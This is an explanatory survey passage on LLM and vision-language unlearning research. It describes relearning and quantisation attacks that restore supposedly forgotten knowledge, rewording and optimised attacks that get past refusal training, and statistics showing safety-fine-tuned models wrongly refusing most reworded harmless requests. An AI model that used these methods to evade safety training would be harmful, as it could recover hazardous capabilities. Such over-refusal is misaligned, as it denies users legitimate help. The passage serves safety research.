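Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish removed knowledge from hidden knowledge. If a model scores well after being retrained on the facts it was supposed to forget, that is weak evidence that the knowledge was only hidden, because the retraining may have taught it those facts again. So they used facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.

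They split these facts into five groups of 157 and made the model, mainly Llama 3 8B, unlearn all five. They then retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. A model that had lost the facts should still do badly on that group, but with each of the three main methods, the model recovered at least 88% of its earlier accuracy on facts from its original training. The questions were multiple choice, so lucky guesses inflate that figure somewhat, but accuracy did return close to its original level.

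Facts that the researchers had added later by fine-tuning seemed harder to recover. TOFU also adds its invented authors by fine-tuning. This makes it practical to compare unlearning with retraining, but it may also make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training an unlearned model on unrelated data could almost completely restore its earlier performance. Simple changes to the prompt sometimes raised accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold.

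Knowledge can also return with no further training at all. Developers often use quantisation, which stores weights less precisely so that a model needs less memory. Zhang and colleagues found that models unlearned with some protection for other knowledge kept 21% of the target knowledge on average at full precision, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. The reason is rounding:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}(w/\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

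$N$ is the number of bits and $\Delta$ is the gap between adjacent values a weight can take. If the largest weight is 200, the gap is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 7. At 4 bits both values round to 0, which erases the change. At 8 bits they round to different values, and 8-bit models did behave much like the full-precision ones.

In the Harry Potter test, quantising a model trained with NPO and retain-set training raised its score for reproducing the novels' text from 0.4 to 66.0. For a model retrained without the novels, the score fell from 14.3 to 13.6. Zhang and colleagues suggest making larger changes to selected parts of the model. In a tuned version of the same test, this approach cut the quantised score from 66.0 to 0, but the retain-set score fell from 53.2 to 43.2.

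Sijia Liu's group has tried to make unlearning harder to reverse. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, treat relearning as a small change $\delta$ to the weights and prepare for the worst one:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

At each step, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) finds the weight change of size $\rho$ that would most weaken the forgetting, then updates the model so that the forgetting would survive it. This favours weights where small changes make little difference. The table gives the share of WMDP biology questions that the model answered wrongly, so higher is better. Random guessing would give about 75%.

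| Relearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| 20 examples, one pass | 57% | 70% |
| 20 examples, three passes | 37% | 59% |
| 40 examples, one pass | 39% | 50% |
| 60 examples, one pass | 37% | 45% |

The defence helps in every case, and accuracy on general knowledge falls only from 44% to 42%. Still, 60 examples are enough to undo most of the forgetting. That isn't surprising, because the method prepares the model only for changes up to size $\rho$, and an attacker can make larger ones. When the team raised $\rho$ from 0.01 to 0.1, unlearning worked less well. The invariance penalty from a paper Yao co-authored has a similar aim, but it prepares the model for training on unrelated tasks.

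Work from 2026 has not solved the problem. The method in *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 in one TOFU comparison, where NPO scored 0.640, but it also did worse after the researchers trained the model on the forget set again. Deeb and Roger's argument implies that this test can't distinguish recovering knowledge from learning it anew. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a better comparison by applying the same relearning to a retrained model. Its new method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent, NPO or training the model to answer "I don't know", but the forgotten answers still came back more readily than in the retrained model.

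## Can unlearning make a vision-language model safer than training it to refuse?

In *Safety Mirage*, published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Chen and colleagues found that unlearning was much safer than refusal training when harmful requests were reworded. The unlearned models were also far less likely to refuse harmless requests, though a model trained to refuse did slightly better on the original wording of the harmful ones. But the tests can't show that the unlearned models had lost any harmful knowledge, and other work from 2026 gives reason to doubt that they had.

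### What refusal training can teach by accident

Safety fine-tuning trains a model further on example requests and approved replies so that it refuses harmful requests. Chen and colleagues studied it in LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that converts an image into a form an ordinary language model can process. They trained it on VLGuard, a dataset that pairs images with safe requests and normal answers, or with unsafe requests and refusals.

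The safe and unsafe requests also differ in ways unrelated to harm. Some common wording appears in more than 80% of the safe requests, while other wording appears only in unsafe ones. A model can therefore lower its training error by linking the wording to the reply, without learning much about what makes a request harmful. This is a spurious correlation, like the one an image classifier relies on when it identifies an object by its usual background.

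Small rewordings that keep a request's meaning can then defeat the training. The shortcut also makes the model refuse harmless requests that are worded like the unsafe ones.

The evidence for this explanation is good. When Chen and colleagues hid the suspect words from the fine-tuned model, its probability of refusing moved in the direction they expected. Ordinary paraphrases had little effect. Changes to the image hardly mattered either. With added noise, blur or altered colours, the model still gave harmful answers to about 54% of reworded requests. A model trained on SPA-VL, another safety dataset, had similar weaknesses, but the cause is less clear because wording separates refusals from answers less neatly in SPA-VL.

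Filtering the training data didn't help. The team retrained LLaVA without the image–text examples that an automatic filter had flagged as unsafe. The new model gave harmful answers to 65.66% of VLGuard's unsafe requests, compared with 64.25% for the original. The language model inside LLaVA had probably learned the harmful material from text before it was trained with images.

### Two ways to forget without refusals

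Unlearning balances a forget term against a retain term, as usual, but the forget term contains no refusal for the model to copy. Chen and colleagues call this "label-free". Someone still has to sort the requests into safe and unsafe, so a model could in principle use the wording to tell the groups apart, but it has no standard refusal to attach to that wording.

They tried two methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, who designed it to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. It changes the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, by minimising

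$$\ell_u(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_u}\,\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,v\rVert_2^2$$

Here $D_u$ is the set of unsafe examples and $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activations on example $x$ in a few chosen layers. The vector $v$ is random and $c$ sets its size. Training pushes the activations for all unsafe examples towards the same meaningless target, so later layers have little to build a relevant answer from. A second term keeps activations on the retain set close to those of the original model.

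Chen and colleagues applied this to layers 4, 5 and 6, with $c = 10$. Each example combined an unsafe request with a harmful answer from the original model. They had to adjust the layers and $c$ to suit vision-language models. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes a variant that sets $c$ automatically from the size of the activations.

The other method is NPO, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed as a gentler alternative to gradient ascent. It minimises

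$$\ell_u(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^\beta)\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The ratio $r$ is the probability that the current model gives to the unsafe data, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. It starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Differentiating the loss with respect to $\log r$ gives the strength of the push on each example:

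$$\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$$

For gradient ascent, the same calculation always gives 1, so the push never weakens. With NPO and $\beta = 1$, the push starts at $2/(1+1) = 1$ and falls to $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18, once the probability has dropped to a tenth of its original value.

| Ratio $r$ | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
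| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

A smaller $\beta$ makes the push fade more slowly, and as $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.6 and applied NPO to only the unsafe requests, without harmful answers.

Both methods were designed for text-only models. Applied unchanged to a vision-language model, they often made training unstable or wrecked the model altogether. The remedy was a larger retain loss:

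$$\ell_r = \ell_{\mathrm{ft}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{mu,r}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on harmless examples, and the second is the retain term from RMU or NPO. The team weighted them equally, with $\alpha = 1$. The harmless examples include VLGuard's safe requests, whose wording is uneven, so the model may still learn a weaker form of the shortcut.

### How the models handled reworded requests

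The table gives VLGuard results for the 7-billion-weight version of LLaVA-1.5. Mixed safety fine-tuning combines the safety examples with ordinary training data. Lower is better in every column.

| Model | Harmful answers, original wording | Harmful answers, reworded | Wrongful refusals, original wording | Wrongful refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64.25% | 90.27% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
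| Mixed safety fine-tuning | 0.23% | 54.98% | 4.48% | 91.76% |
| NPO | 2.49% | 12.92% | 2.51% | 11.69% |
| RMU | 1.29% | 10.18% | 1.25% | 7.56% |

Safety fine-tuning looks like the best choice if only the original wording is tested. After rewording, the fine-tuned model answers more than half of the harmful requests and refuses nearly all of the safe ones. Both unlearned models also get worse, but by far less. Their decline fits the suspicion that some of the shortcut survives.

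Part of the rise in harmful answers comes from the scoring. A reworded request counts as answered if any of three versions gets a harmful reply, and three tries succeed more often than one, even against the unmodified model. With a single rewording, unlearning still does clearly better, with rates of 6.99% for NPO and 5.06% for RMU, compared with 24.66% for mixed fine-tuning.

Unlearning's advantage is smaller on SPA-VL, whose requests were not part of the training. On the original wording, mixed fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 14.34% of requests, compared with 18.49% for NPO and 17.73% for RMU. Rewording raised these rates to 37.73%, 24.15% and 22.64%. RMU's lead over fine-tuning after rewording is about 15 percentage points, compared with 45 on VLGuard. The fine-tuned model still wrongly refused far more of SPA-VL's safe requests, 68.68% before rewording and 98.87% after it, while both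 unlearned models stayed below 20%.

Unlearning lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions by up to about two points. On VQAv2, a common test, accuracy fell from 78.53% to 77.34% with NPO and 77.04% with RMU, while mixed fine-tuning kept it at 78.23%. Developers can recover most of the loss by giving up some safety. Training with RMU on only a tenth of the unsafe examples kept VQAv2 accuracy at 78.32%, but the rate of harmful answers to reworded requests rose to 22.12%.

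According to the abstract by Chen and colleagues, unlearning reduces attack success by up to 60.27% and unnecessary refusals by over 84.20%. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and the proportional reductions are about 87% and 92%. The first figure is the drop from 69.23% to 8.96% on a larger LLaVA model with 13 billion weights, which is the paper's largest gap between a model trained to refuse and an unlearned one on reworded harmful requests. The second is the drop from 91.76% to 7.56% in the table.

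Chen and colleagues also tested an attack optimised by computer search. RMU gave harmful answers in 2.26% of cases, NPO in 3.87% and mixed fine-tuning in 5.54%. But they optimised the attack against the unmodified model and then used it on the others. An attacker who optimised directly against an unlearned model might do much better. Yao's earlier denoiser similarly failed against attackers who knew about it.

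### Whether the harmful knowledge has gone

Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks hazardous knowledge even if someone gets past its safeguards. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues describe unlearning as "direct removal of unsafe content", but a model's replies don't establish that the content has been removed.

| Reply to harmful requests, original wording | Mixed safety fine-tuning | NPO | RMU |
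|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.23% | 2.49% | 1.29% |
| Irrelevant | 0% | 46.42% | 93.96% |
| Refusal | 99.77% | 51.09% | 4.75% |

A model trained with RMU almost never refuses. It usually replies with something unrelated to the request, as one would expect after training that scrambles activations on unsafe input. The harmful knowledge could still be in the weights, with the model unable to use it when a request resembles those in the forget set. A model trained with NPO refuses about half the time even though its training included no refusals to imitate, perhaps because the original model could already refuse and NPO made the alternatives less likely.

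This also makes RMU's low rate of wrongful refusals less impressive, since a model that refuses only 4.75% of harmful requests will refuse few harmless ones. It would be more useful to know how often the model gives irrelevant answers to harmless requests, but the paper reports irrelevant answers separately only for harmful ones. The VQAv2 score shows that the model can still answer ordinary questions, but that test doesn't use reworded requests from VLGuard.

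The scoring may also overstate safety. Another vision-language model judged whether each reply addressed the request, with instructions to mark vague, badly written or nonsensical replies as irrelevant, so a badly written reply containing some dangerous information could count as safe. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared a different automatic judge with human reviewers and found that it missed about half of the unsafe replies overall, and a larger share of those from unlearned models.

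Their experiments also show that forgetting can depend on the form of a request. They used gradient ascent together with refusal training to unlearn harmful material in LLaVA-1.5 and two other models. Much of the harmful behaviour returned when the models received the same content in a different form. They conclude that unlearning had changed the models' usual responses without erasing the underlying knowledge. They didn't test NPO or RMU, so the finding may not hold for those methods, but the *Safety Mirage* results rest on the same LLaVA model.

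Relearning would be a stronger test of removal, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it. *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests relearning on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but with famous faces instead of harmful requests. The model had to forget three people and still recognise seven others. The forgetting score is the share of photographs of the three people for which the model doesn't give the right name.

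After RMU, the score was 54.00%. Retraining on 1% of the forget set, a dozen or so photographs, lowered it to 22.33%, about the same as the original model's 22.67%. As in other relearning tests, the retraining may simply have taught the model the names again. The drop also depended on how the evaluators phrased the question. With different wording, the score fell only from 98.00% to 95.67%.

NPO looked much more durable, scoring 99.67% both before and after the same retraining, but this was because the model could hardly name anyone. Even before retraining, it recognised the seven people it should have remembered in only 4.71% of photographs, down from 81.14%. This may be the kind of collapse that Chen and colleagues added ordinary training to prevent.

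### Better refusal data and newer models

The results show that unlearning beats refusal training on VLGuard, but not that it would do so on better data. A direct comparison would balance the wording of VLGuard's safe and unsafe requests and then repeat the safety fine-tuning. *Safety Mirage* doesn't include a model trained this way, but if the diagnosis is right, balancing the wording should remove much of the weakness.

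Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, did improve the data, but in a different way, with examples that contain several images and require the model to reason about safety from them. They report far fewer successful attacks on several safety tests and a gain of 0.83% in average accuracy across five general benchmarks, where RMU and NPO usually lost a little. Chen and colleagues cite this work but don't compare their models with it, so it is unclear which approach handles rewording better.

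Other researchers still use unlearning but change its target or method. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) targets the misleading correlations themselves. Balaji and colleagues limit unlearning to the parts of a model that most affect how it handles both text and image requests. In their tests, this made harmful behaviour harder to recover.

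Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only models with 7 and 13 billion weights, on standard benchmarks, and that larger models may behave differently. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (2026) tests an unlearning method on newer models of similar size, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, using collections of hateful and Covid-related memes. It warns that stronger prompts or unfamiliar combinations of text and images could still bring the knowledge back.
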